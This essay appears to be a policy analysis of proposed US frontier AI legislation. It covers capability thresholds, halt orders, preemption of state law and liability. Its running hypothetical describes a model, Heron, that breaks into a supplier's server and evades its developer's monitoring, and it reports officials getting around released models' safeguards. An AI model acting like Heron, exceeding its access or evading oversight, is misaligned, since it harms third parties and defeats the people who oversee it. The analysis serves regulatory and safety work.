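Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using all four measures seems better than relying on any single number, although the law would need a rule for when they conflict.

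### A threshold for a model that does not exist

The fifth principle covers training as well as deployment, so the threshold has to apply before there is a finished model to measure. Northgate's 170 is a forecast, and the real score might be 164 or 176.

A drafter could reuse the forecasts and the tests of saved copies from the risk assessments. Before starting training, a company whose forecast came within, say, five points of 165 would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. A company with a lower forecast could start, but would have to stop if a saved copy reached 165.

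Perplexity is more useful as a trigger for full capability tests than as a limit in its own right. A company can calculate it throughout pretraining, and Kaplan says it can help forecast how strong a model will be afterward. He also argues that it sets a rough minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. Low perplexity is therefore a good reason to order a full test, but high perplexity should never exempt a model from testing. Training compute can likewise be a reason to test a model but never a reason to exempt it. Reinforcement learning would need its own checks, since it can add much capability with almost no change in loss.

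### A license to train

Parekh calls the combination of the threshold and the power to block a model after testing "something close to a license to train". That is accurate for Calder, which cannot train its next model until it satisfies an agency. But a company that stays well below 165 needs nobody's permission. And if the law requires the agency to approve any company that meets the standard, officials could not reject Northgate just because they disliked it or thought the industry was moving too fast.

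How close the system comes to licensing depends mainly on what happens if the agency does nothing. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the US government and usually wait 30 days, then may go ahead unless the government acts. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has to wait for a license, however long that takes. An understaffed agency would let nearly every training run through under the merger rule and hold up nearly every one under the reactor rule.

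Amodei's word "blocking" could describe either rule. The reactor rule fits the fifth principle better, because the principle requires safety to have improved before a model goes further, and a company that starts training by default hasn't shown that improvement. Under the merger rule, the threshold would add little to the second principle except a deadline for officials. But the reactor rule would need a time limit for decisions and a published standard, or the agency could stop a company indefinitely without giving a reason.

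### Altman and Brockman's version

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a separate statement, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman says the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow.

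The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is almost the same as Amodei's fifth principle. His outline doesn't include the limit on capability relative to people, and allows a model to be arbitrarily capable if its safeguards are good enough.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Parekh finds no role for government in the essay. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the essay, which gives no number that a company could exceed,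 but less fair to Pachocki, who at least named a range worth worrying about and the kind of progress he would want first.

Pachocki's version would also change the incentives. His limit would lift when monitoring research reaches a milestone, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Until then, Northgate would have to wait along with Calder, however good its own safeguards were. Northgate would lose its reward for being ahead, but both companies would have a reason to share safety research, because neither could proceed until the milestone was reached. Under Amodei's thresholds, Northgate would profit from keeping its monitoring methods secret. A statute could avoid this by requiring any company that passes a threshold to publish the monitoring methods it used to do so, except for details that would help someone evade them.

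### Too weak

People who want AI development to stop or slow down much more think thresholds would take effect too late. Westover compares relying on them to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected.

Westover also doubts that anyone can currently make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Approval would then depend on the judgment of officials under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and a dangerous project might gain official approval. Blocking a model also does not stop someone from stealing the methods behind it.

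Amodei's version avoids some of these problems. Westover objects mainly to rules that block deployment, whereas Amodei would also block training and make security one of the conditions for continuing. A lower threshold would also start the slowdown earlier. But none of this helps if nobody knows which safeguards are adequate. The example's pass mark of stopping 95 out of 100 break-ins is invented, and no one can yet say whether a model at 170 needs 95, 99.9 or some entirely different protection.

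Blocked companies would also keep finding better methods that they weren't yet allowed to use, a stock that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If Calder spent a year below the threshold and then passed it, its next model might jump from 165 to 200, far beyond anything its safeguards had faced. Larsen and colleagues are criticizing a perplexity limit, but their criticism also applies to capability thresholds. Several closely spaced thresholds, with a new review at each, would make such a jump harder.

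The disagreement is partly about timing. In August, Lifland and colleagues said their best guess at the ideal system was a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors, but they warned that it needed more preparation. In November, Westover rejected relying on such judgments immediately. He would first restrict research directly and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment. A drafter could do much the same by combining Amodei's two methods. The law would limit compute from the first day, and a company could escape the limit by meeting the safety standard once a credible one exists.

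### Too broad

Opponents of slowing down worry that a threshold nobody can pass would stop the industry. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post by wolajacy (2026), argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare investors away and the money might not come back. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of human extinction. Even Westover lists a pause that lasts too long among the dangers of safety-based blocking, because it would delay AI's benefits and could let an adversary get ahead.

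The argument about investment applies less to thresholds than to a general pause. Calder could still sell its existing model, and Northgate could keep advancing. Parekh points out that thresholds, unlike a compute limit, would not directly reduce demand for chips. But if every company failed the standard for a year, investors would see little difference from a pause.

A threshold on general capability is also imprecise, because it would hold back a model that had improved only at chemistry or translation along with one that had learned to break into power grids. Separate thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and automated research would make it easier to match each danger with a safeguard. But they might miss a danger nobody had thought to test for, which is Pachocki's reason for wanting a general measure. A drafter could use both kinds, so that crossing a general threshold would trigger a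 full assessment, while crossing a specific one would stop the model until the matching safeguards were in place.

Leicht gives opponents of regulation a reason to accept some form of pacing. If AI moves so fast that politicians panic, they may shut down a company or ban new models, and a planned slowdown could help the industry avoid that.

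## The agency that could order a halt, and the legal limits on it

Amodei wants a "qualified agency" to decide questions such as whether Calder's repaired monitoring is good enough for Calder to train its next model. The agency would have the power to order a halt, meaning a temporary stop to a model's training, internal deployment or release.

Three of Amodei's five principles depend on an agency that could order a halt. The government can block a model only if an official judges its risk unacceptable. Officials would also have to lengthen the waiting period when necessary, settle disputes about which models it covers, and compare a company's safeguards with its model's capabilities at each threshold. The other two principles, risk assessments and embedded evaluators, could do some good even with an office that only collected reports.

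### The federal AI center

Amodei suggests the federal AI center for this role, but it would need new powers from Congress. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and has no tradition of giving companies orders. No act of Congress created the center, so a commerce secretary could reorganize or close it.

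The Trump administration has renamed the center twice. The second change followed an executive order of September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The agency is in poor condition. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That would cover only 25 salaries at the entry-level pay of around $400,000 that Karpf saw Anthropic advertise, with nothing left for other expenses. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also the center's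 acting director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. They have a point, because an official who orders a company as large as Anthropic to stop will need the president's support. But a center that depends on that support is unlikely to halt a company the president wants to protect.

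On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even with more money and a permanent legal basis, the center could not halt a model unless Congress separately gave it that power.

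### The June export order

The government has already taken frontier models off the market once, without a procedure designed for it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and within days the Commerce Department required a license for any foreign person to use them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that this forced Anthropic to shut the models down, after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

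About two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Commerce then lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

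Commerce issued the order quickly, which would have been valuable if the models were as easy to misuse as officials believed. But the regulation it cited was a poor fit, because it concerns military-intelligence users from a set list of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review.

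Parekh says Amodei wants a defined process so that blocking decisions are not arbitrary or secretive, and the June order was arguably both. A watchdog group has already sued over the secrecy, seeking records of a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

At the other extreme, Anthropic's October draft bill would let a judge in Washington halt a model, but only for an imminent, catastrophic risk, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains. Bot Mutiny adds that an evaluator who found such a risk would have up to 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, which is plausible because Commerce can currently act by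 sending a letter. Requiring a judge's approval before a halt protects companies well, but the judge would have to evaluate unfamiliar technical evidence while the model was still running.

### A halt from start to finish

Amodei's call for a well-defined administrative process leaves the steps open, so those below come mainly from ordinary US administrative law, with invented deadlines.

Suppose that a few days after Heron broke into the supplier's server, an embedded evaluator reports on Monday, May 10, 2027, that Heron's monitoring missed 40 of 100 simulated break-ins.

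1. **Finding.** The center's staff check the evaluator's work and write down why the risk to the public is unacceptable. The standard comes from Amodei, and the written record from ordinary law. A court judges an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, so the center cannot rescue a weak finding with better arguments later.
2. **Notice.** On May 11 the center sends the company its finding, the evidence and the order it proposes. This step is inferred from the constitutional right to due process. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it, even though the president had acted on national security grounds. The center could therefore keep the classified details of a biology test secret, but not its whole case.
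3. **Answer.** The company has a week to respond, which is also inferred from due process. It might show that 30 of the 40 missed break-ins were on machines Heron cannot reach, and offer to take Heron off the others until it has repaired the monitoring. Many cases would probably end here.
4. **Order.** If the answer is not good enough, the center halts Heron's internal deployment on May 20. Amodei's outline determines what an order can stop, and ordinary law requires the center to explain itself. The order should also specify what the company may still do, such as testing the repair, and what would end the halt.
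5. **Expiry or renewal.** The order lapses after 30 days unless the center makes a new finding from current evidence. Neither Amodei's outline nor general administrative law requires an expiry date, so Congress would have to choose one.
6. **Court review.** The company can sue as soon as it receives the order and ask a court to suspend it. This is ordinary law too. The court does not test Heron itself. It checks whether the center stayed within its powers, considered the important evidence and gave a reasonable explanation.

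Ten days would be far too long if Heron were still inside the supplier's server. In a real emergency, the Constitution allows the government to act first and hear the company promptly afterward. Congress could let the center issue an immediate order lasting at most 14 days, and the company would get notice and a chance to answer within that time. Federal judges work under a similar limit when they issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side.

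An expiry date protects companies if the center fails to lift a halt, but an understaffed center might let a justified halt lapse. That risk is smaller if the law requires companies to get approval before training models that reach a threshold. A company waiting for approval could not start training anyway, so the center would need halt orders mainly for models it had already allowed.

### Clinical holds and grounded aircraft

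Two federal agencies already have similar powers. The Food and Drug Administration can stop a drug trial with a clinical hold, and the Federal Aviation Administration can issue emergency orders against airlines, pilots or whole types of aircraft.

| | FDA clinical hold | FAA emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unreasonable risk to the people in a trial, or too little information to assess the risk | An emergency in air safety that requires immediate action |
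| Speed | Immediate, by telephone if necessary; written reasons within 30 days | Immediate, with or without notice |
| Evidence | The FDA's assessment of the available data; missing data can be enough | The FAA's judgment that there is an emergency; it must prove its case if an airline or pilot appeals the loss of a certificate |
| End | When the FDA lifts it; the FDA must answer a complete request to do so within 30 days | When the FAA withdraws it or a reviewer overturns it |
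| Appeal | Within the FDA, then to a federal court | For certificates, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), then a federal appeals court; for a grounded aircraft type, directly to an appeals court |

A power like the FDA's to act on missing information would be particularly useful for AI, because tests can rarely show that a model is safe. In 2018 the FDA refused to let Vanda Pharmaceuticals run a trial longer than 12 weeks until it had completed a nine-month toxicity study in non-rodent animals. Vanda sued, and in 2020 a federal court upheld the FDA's decision without requiring the agency to prove that the drug was dangerous. A similar AI rule would let the center halt Heron because the company had not tested its monitoring, without waiting for a break-in.

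The Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, opposes an "FDA for AI," arguing that drug approval is expensive, slow and centralized, and still cannot prove that a drug is safe for everyone. That fairly describes approval to sell a drug. A clinical hold works differently, because a company may generally begin a trial 30 days after submitting its plan unless the FDA objects. The criticism applies much better to a capability threshold that no company may pass without permission.

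The FDA generally keeps holds confidential, though listed companies often announce them to investors. If Amodei wants to avoid secretive decisions, the law would have to require the center to publish each halt, with sensitive details removed.

The best-known FAA emergency order grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. After a second crash on March 10, 2019, the FAA said on March 12 that it saw no basis for grounding the plane, although China and the European Union had already done so. The next day it received better satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage, both suggesting similarities to the first crash, and grounded the plane within hours. By then, 346 people had died in the two crashes. The order lasted 20 months.

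An AI agency would also find it harder than an aviation regulator does to tell whether a company was obeying an order to halt. Anyone can see whether an airliner is flying, but only someone with access to a company's computing records, such as an embedded evaluator, could see whether a training run had stopped.

The appeal process for certificates may be the most useful part of the FAA's system. When the FAA takes away an airline's certificate with immediate effect, the airline has two days to challenge the claim of an emergency before the NTSB, a separate agency. The NTSB must rule on that challenge within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. No equivalent body exists for AI, but Congress could send appeals of emergency halts to the federal appeals court in Washington, with the same deadlines.

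### What clear wording could fix

A company fighting a halt would probably first argue that Congress never gave the center the power to order one. Under the major questions doctrine, courts do not let an agency claim a power of great economic and political importance based on vague wording. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended a national eviction ban that officials had based on a public health law allowing measures they judged necessary. The Court applied the doctrine by name to a climate rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

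If Congress only put the center into law and told it to promote safe AI, a halt would very likely fail this test. Congress could fix this with one clear sentence saying that the center may order a frontier company to stop training, internally deploying or releasing a model. The company could then argue that the phrase "unacceptable risk" gives an agency too much of Congress's authority. Such arguments have almost always failed since 1935, and the Supreme Court rejected another in 2025. This one would be even weaker if the law listed specific risks and factors for the center to consider.

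The wording of definitions has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* to decide for themselves what a statute means. Before that, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. If the law does not specify when internal deployment begins, a judge will decide whether one researcher's first use of Heron counts.

*Loper Bright* still lets Congress explicitly authorize an agency to define a term, and courts then check that the definition is reasonable and within the limits Congress set. The law could therefore require the center to define "significantly greater capabilities" by regulation and update the definition every year. Judges also still tend to defer to an agency's technical findings, such as whether Heron's monitoring missed 40 break-ins, when the evidence supports them.

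### Code and the First Amendment

Even a clearly worded law is subject to the Constitution, and a company could claim that a halt restricts its speech. Several federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

Model weights are harder to describe as speech because people don't write or read them, though a model's answers look more like speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The law is unsettled, but an order to halt training or internal deployment should be relatively safe from a free-speech challenge because the company isn't publishing anything. An order against publishing the weights for anyone to download would be the most vulnerable.

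The center would have a strong case if it halted Heron for breaking into networks, but a very weak one if it objected to Heron's political answers. Congress could reduce the risk by barring the center from considering opinions expressed by a model or its developer.

A court has already blocked government retaliation against Anthropic. The Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused the department's demands about what Claude should be able to do. The government also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. According to Techdirt, a federal court in California permanently blocked these actions in August 2026, finding that they were arbitrary and violated the First Amendment and due process. The same court had earlier issued a preliminary order protecting Anthropic during the case. Courts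 can evidently stop a politically motivated order, at least when the motive is as well documented as it was in this case.

### Who controls the agency

Congress has less room to protect the center from the president. The president can fire the commerce secretary at any time, so the center will never be very independent while it remains in that department. Congress could create a separate agency, but in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president must be free to fire the single director of an agency with substantial executive power.

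A multi-member commission used to offer more protection. In 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress can no longer count on such limits on removal to keep an AI regulator independent.

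Giving technical staff the final decision would not work either. Under *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), an official whose decisions no superior can review generally needs a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The center's director would need both, unless a confirmed official such as the commerce secretary could overturn a halt.

Congress could at least make political interference visible. It could require the center to publish its staff's technical findings, with secrets removed, and require any official who overrides those findings to sign a written explanation. Embedded evaluators could also send their reports to the relevant committees of Congress. None of this would prevent a bad decision, but officials would find it harder to hide one.

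The courts offer much less help when an agency fails to act. Since 1985 they have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a president told the center to leave a favored company alone, a statute that said the center "may" order a halt would give a court almost nothing to enforce. But someone with a concrete injury, such as the supplier whose server Heron broke into, could sue to enforce a ten-day deadline for responding to an evaluator's report.

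The center's procedure would also have little effect if officials could still take a model off the market with an export-control letter like the one in June. Congress would have to make the halt procedure the only way to stop a model in the United States on safety grounds, and limit export controls to actual transfers abroad. It would also have to define those transfers narrowly, because the June letter applied to models running inside the country by requiring a license for every foreign user.

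## State laws and company liability under a federal statute

Federal officials might choose not to use a halt procedure against a dangerous model. State governments and injured people could still act against it, unless Congress had taken away their power to do so.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can choose how much state law to override. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more, while a federal ceiling prevents them from requiring more.

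Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a break-in like Heron's at the supplier, and a state gives them 72 hours. A developer discovers the break-in at noon on Monday, May 3. If the federal law is a floor, the developer must tell the state by noon on Thursday and the federal center by May 18. If it is a ceiling, the state deadline has no force. If Congress does not say which, a judge has to decide. The judge would probably uphold the state deadline, because a report on Thursday would satisfy both laws, but the developer could argue that Congress chose 15 days to give developers time to investigate first.

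### What "most areas" might leave out

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants any federal bill to "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states "free to go further in most areas". The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for exceptions.

The best clue to what they might be is Cimino's defense of Anthropic's draft bill in October. In his statement, reproduced by Mowshowitz, he favors common federal standards for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He also promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

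If Amodei has the same exceptions in mind, the state loses its 72-hour deadline. A reporting deadline would be an odd place to start overriding state law, because a company can meet all such deadlines by meeting the earliest. Different waiting periods would cause more trouble. If Congress required 90 days and California required 180, a company with its researchers in California would have to wait 180 days or move them. The case for a single national rule is stronger for waiting periods, capability thresholds and halts than for reports.

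The October draft would have taken more power from the states than Cimino's description suggests. Hashim reports that it would have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino later called the preemption language "not precise enough". Mowshowitz would accept federal preemption on matters such as deepfakes and child safety but almost none on frontier models, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's draft.

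### Earlier attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. Amodei publicly opposed this as "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in Weinberg, *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*). Seventeen Republican governors also objected, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed later that year.

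President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He also asked White House officials to recommend preemption legislation, and a framework followed in March, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The framework creates no binding obligations (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

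The order has not stopped states from regulating frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its own law in May. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that opponents of regulation helped bring about state laws by blocking federal action. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed a related effort at the Federal Communications Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The order did, however, create uncertainty about the broadband money. Colorado has also replaced its law on algorithmic bias with one that is easier on business, but that does not show the order was the reason.

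The Great American AI Act, the House draft from June 2026, would for three years displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, it would impose federal requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. It exempts state laws on the use or deployment of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, that describes the three states' frontier laws as "federalized". According to the document, state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

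It is unclear how many other laws the draft would displace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states could not do. By the same logic, a child-safety rule for chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock worries even more about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater. He considers the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would make the draft as a whole do more harm than good.

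Amodei would accept Congress replacing state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with strong federal versions. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft in July, comes close to that.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What Congress would put in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits |
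| FRONTIER Act | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus emergency orders |
| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier AI laws and the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators; court orders to block a model |
| Amodei's November outline | Some powers, as exceptions to a general floor | The five principles |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives no end date for the FRONTIER Act's clause. The clause is narrower than the June draft's but could last much longer.

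### The case for one national rule

A frontier company trains one model for the whole country because training a separate one for a state such as Illinois would be uneconomical. The strictest large state can therefore end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. In an article quoted by DLA Piper, the June draft's sponsors made the related point that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50.

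The federal government also has abilities that the states lack. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, so Bullock expects lenient audits there, as under Anthropic's October draft. He also notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. A federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and frameworks, and it is better placed to handle national security secrets.

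A federal bill that sets only minimum standards and leaves every state law in place might not pass. Carnegie Endowment (2025), which studied how the United States regulated earlier technologies, found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. Companies have less reason to support a federal law if the state requirements remain. Cimino also says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that does not limit regulation somewhere.

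### The reply

Much of this supports a federal law but not a ceiling on state laws. Congress can give the federal center money, experts and power to write rules while leaving state laws alone. Carnegie also found that differences between state laws don't usually justify preemption on their own. The industry must also be a truly national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice.

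Frontier AI fits that description well, but the savings are still small. Critics quoted by Reason warned in 2025 that 50 transparency laws would be burdensome and that some states wanted audits and even criminal penalties. So far, only three states have passed frontier laws, and Bullock finds their transparency rules substantially identical. Having to meet both a 72-hour deadline in New York and a 15-day one in California is a nuisance for a company's lawyers, but it is hardly a reason to stop every state from trying something better.

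States can also correct mistakes while Congress is stuck. Weinberg argues that several independent bodies working at once will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. This matters more for AI than for most industries, because a federal rule could be out of date within a year. Congress had decades of experience with air travel when it stopped states from regulating airline fares, routes and services in 1978, and LawAI notes that state laws on airlines' liability for damage survived.

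The reply is persuasive on reports, audits and protection for employees, where a company can comply with several laws at once, but weaker on halts. If the federal center allowed a repaired Heron back into use while a state kept it switched off, the company would need to know whose decision was final. A narrow exception could make the federal decision final once the center had examined the same danger, but let a state act when the center had done nothing.

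### Liability when a company has followed the rules

Amodei also wants the law to leave existing tort liability intact, so that people can still sue for harm that someone else wrongfully caused. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies should be responsible, in proportion to their fault, when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. Under this standard, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, even if its model did great damage.

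Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal AI law, also says that existing liability law applies to AI. By contrast, federal law has long protected internet services from many claims over what their users post.

In most US states, following a safety regulation helps a company in court but does not decide the case. A jury may still find that a careful company would have done more. Some states give companies stronger protection through a compliance defense. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a risk if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for that risk. An injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. From 1996 until 2024, Michigan went further and barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs.

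The difference is easier to see if the supplier's server in Heron's break-in also controls a warehouse gate. The gate closes on a visiting delivery driver, leaving him with $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The developer had followed every federal rule, but its engineers had warned in April that the monitoring missed many simulated break-ins, and managers let staff use Heron anyway.

| | No compliance defense | Texas-style presumption | Complete defense |
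|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of following the rules | Evidence that the company was careful | The court presumes the company is not liable | The driver loses |
| What the driver must prove | A careful developer would have fixed the monitoring first, which would have prevented the injury | The same, and that the federal standard was inadequate or the company withheld information | The company broke a federal rule, which caused the injury |
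| Value of the engineers' warning | Strong evidence of carelessness | Strong evidence, if the driver overcomes the presumption | Little, unless a rule required the company to act on it |

Without the defense, a jury might assign 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the supplier for leaving an old security hole open. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the driver would get $280,000 from the developer. With a complete defense, he would get nothing from the developer, and a judge might dismiss the case before his lawyers had seen the warning.

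With this defense, lawsuits would therefore give managers no financial reason to fix a danger they knew about but the federal rules had missed. This seems a strong argument for Amodei's position, because AI rules will miss many dangers.

Liability cannot replace the rules either, as Amodei and Mowshowitz both say. A company worth $2 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can pay at most 2% of it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it far too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and any compensation comes only after the harm.

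Companies have a stronger case for a defense when an agency has examined the specific product, because the agency can weigh an injury against the product's benefits, while a jury sees only the person who was hurt. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's lawsuit over a heart catheter that burst. The FDA had approved the device, and a clause in federal law prevents states from adding different "requirements" for such devices, which the Court read to include the duties that juries enforce. The federal law on prescription drugs had no such clause, and a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after a drug injection keep her award, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

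In October, Cimino cited the rules for high-risk medical devices as a precedent for preemption. He wanted to preserve state liability law, so he presumably did not want the result in *Riegel*, but a drafter who borrowed the wording could produce it by accident. Amodei's capability thresholds would also encourage companies to ask for the same protection. If the center had approved Heron's safeguards before training, the developer would argue that a jury should not second-guess the experts. But an approval in January would be little evidence of whether managers were right to ignore a warning in April.

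A sentence preserving lawsuits might not prevent this. Federal car safety law stated that meeting a standard did not exempt a manufacturer from liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. Besides stating that compliance is no defense, Congress would need to state that the AI standards are minimums and that an agency's approval does not limit the care a jury may expect.

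## Rival companies, China and the case for a binding law

Amodei argues for a federal law because, even if four companies are careful and lawsuits make each company answer for its own mistakes, a fifth can still build a model that harms everyone. He therefore thinks the public should not rely on the companies' promises alone.

Suppose five frontier companies promise not to use a new model for AI research before testing it, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its word. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep the promise is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Raising that to 95% would require each company to be about 99% reliable. In practice their decisions are linked, because they face similar commercial pressures and watch one another. The chance that all five comply could then be as high as 90%, but a breach would probably involve several companies at once.

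A company may break its promise even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. Take Northgate and Calder, the two imaginary companies from the section on thresholds, with invented annual profits:

| | Calder slows down | Calder races |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate slows down | $10 billion each | Northgate $7 billion, Calder $12 billion |
| Northgate races | Northgate $12 billion, Calder $7 billion | $9 billion each |

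Northgate earns $2 billion more by racing, whatever Calder does. Calder has the same incentive, so both race and earn $9 billion each, although they would each earn $10 billion if both slowed down. A fine of more than $2 billion would make slowing down more profitable than racing. If the government caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is too small to change either company's choice.

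The companies can't easily solve this with a contract, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Amodei does think good practices can spread without a law. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This probably works well for practices that attract staff and take little time or money, but a rival has much less reason to copy one that delays it by weeks.

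### What the companies have done without a law

Anthropic will delay pretraining its new model by at least six weeks and use the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, according to Constantin. No security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will judge its own progress, and Johnson quotes Amodei as willing to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

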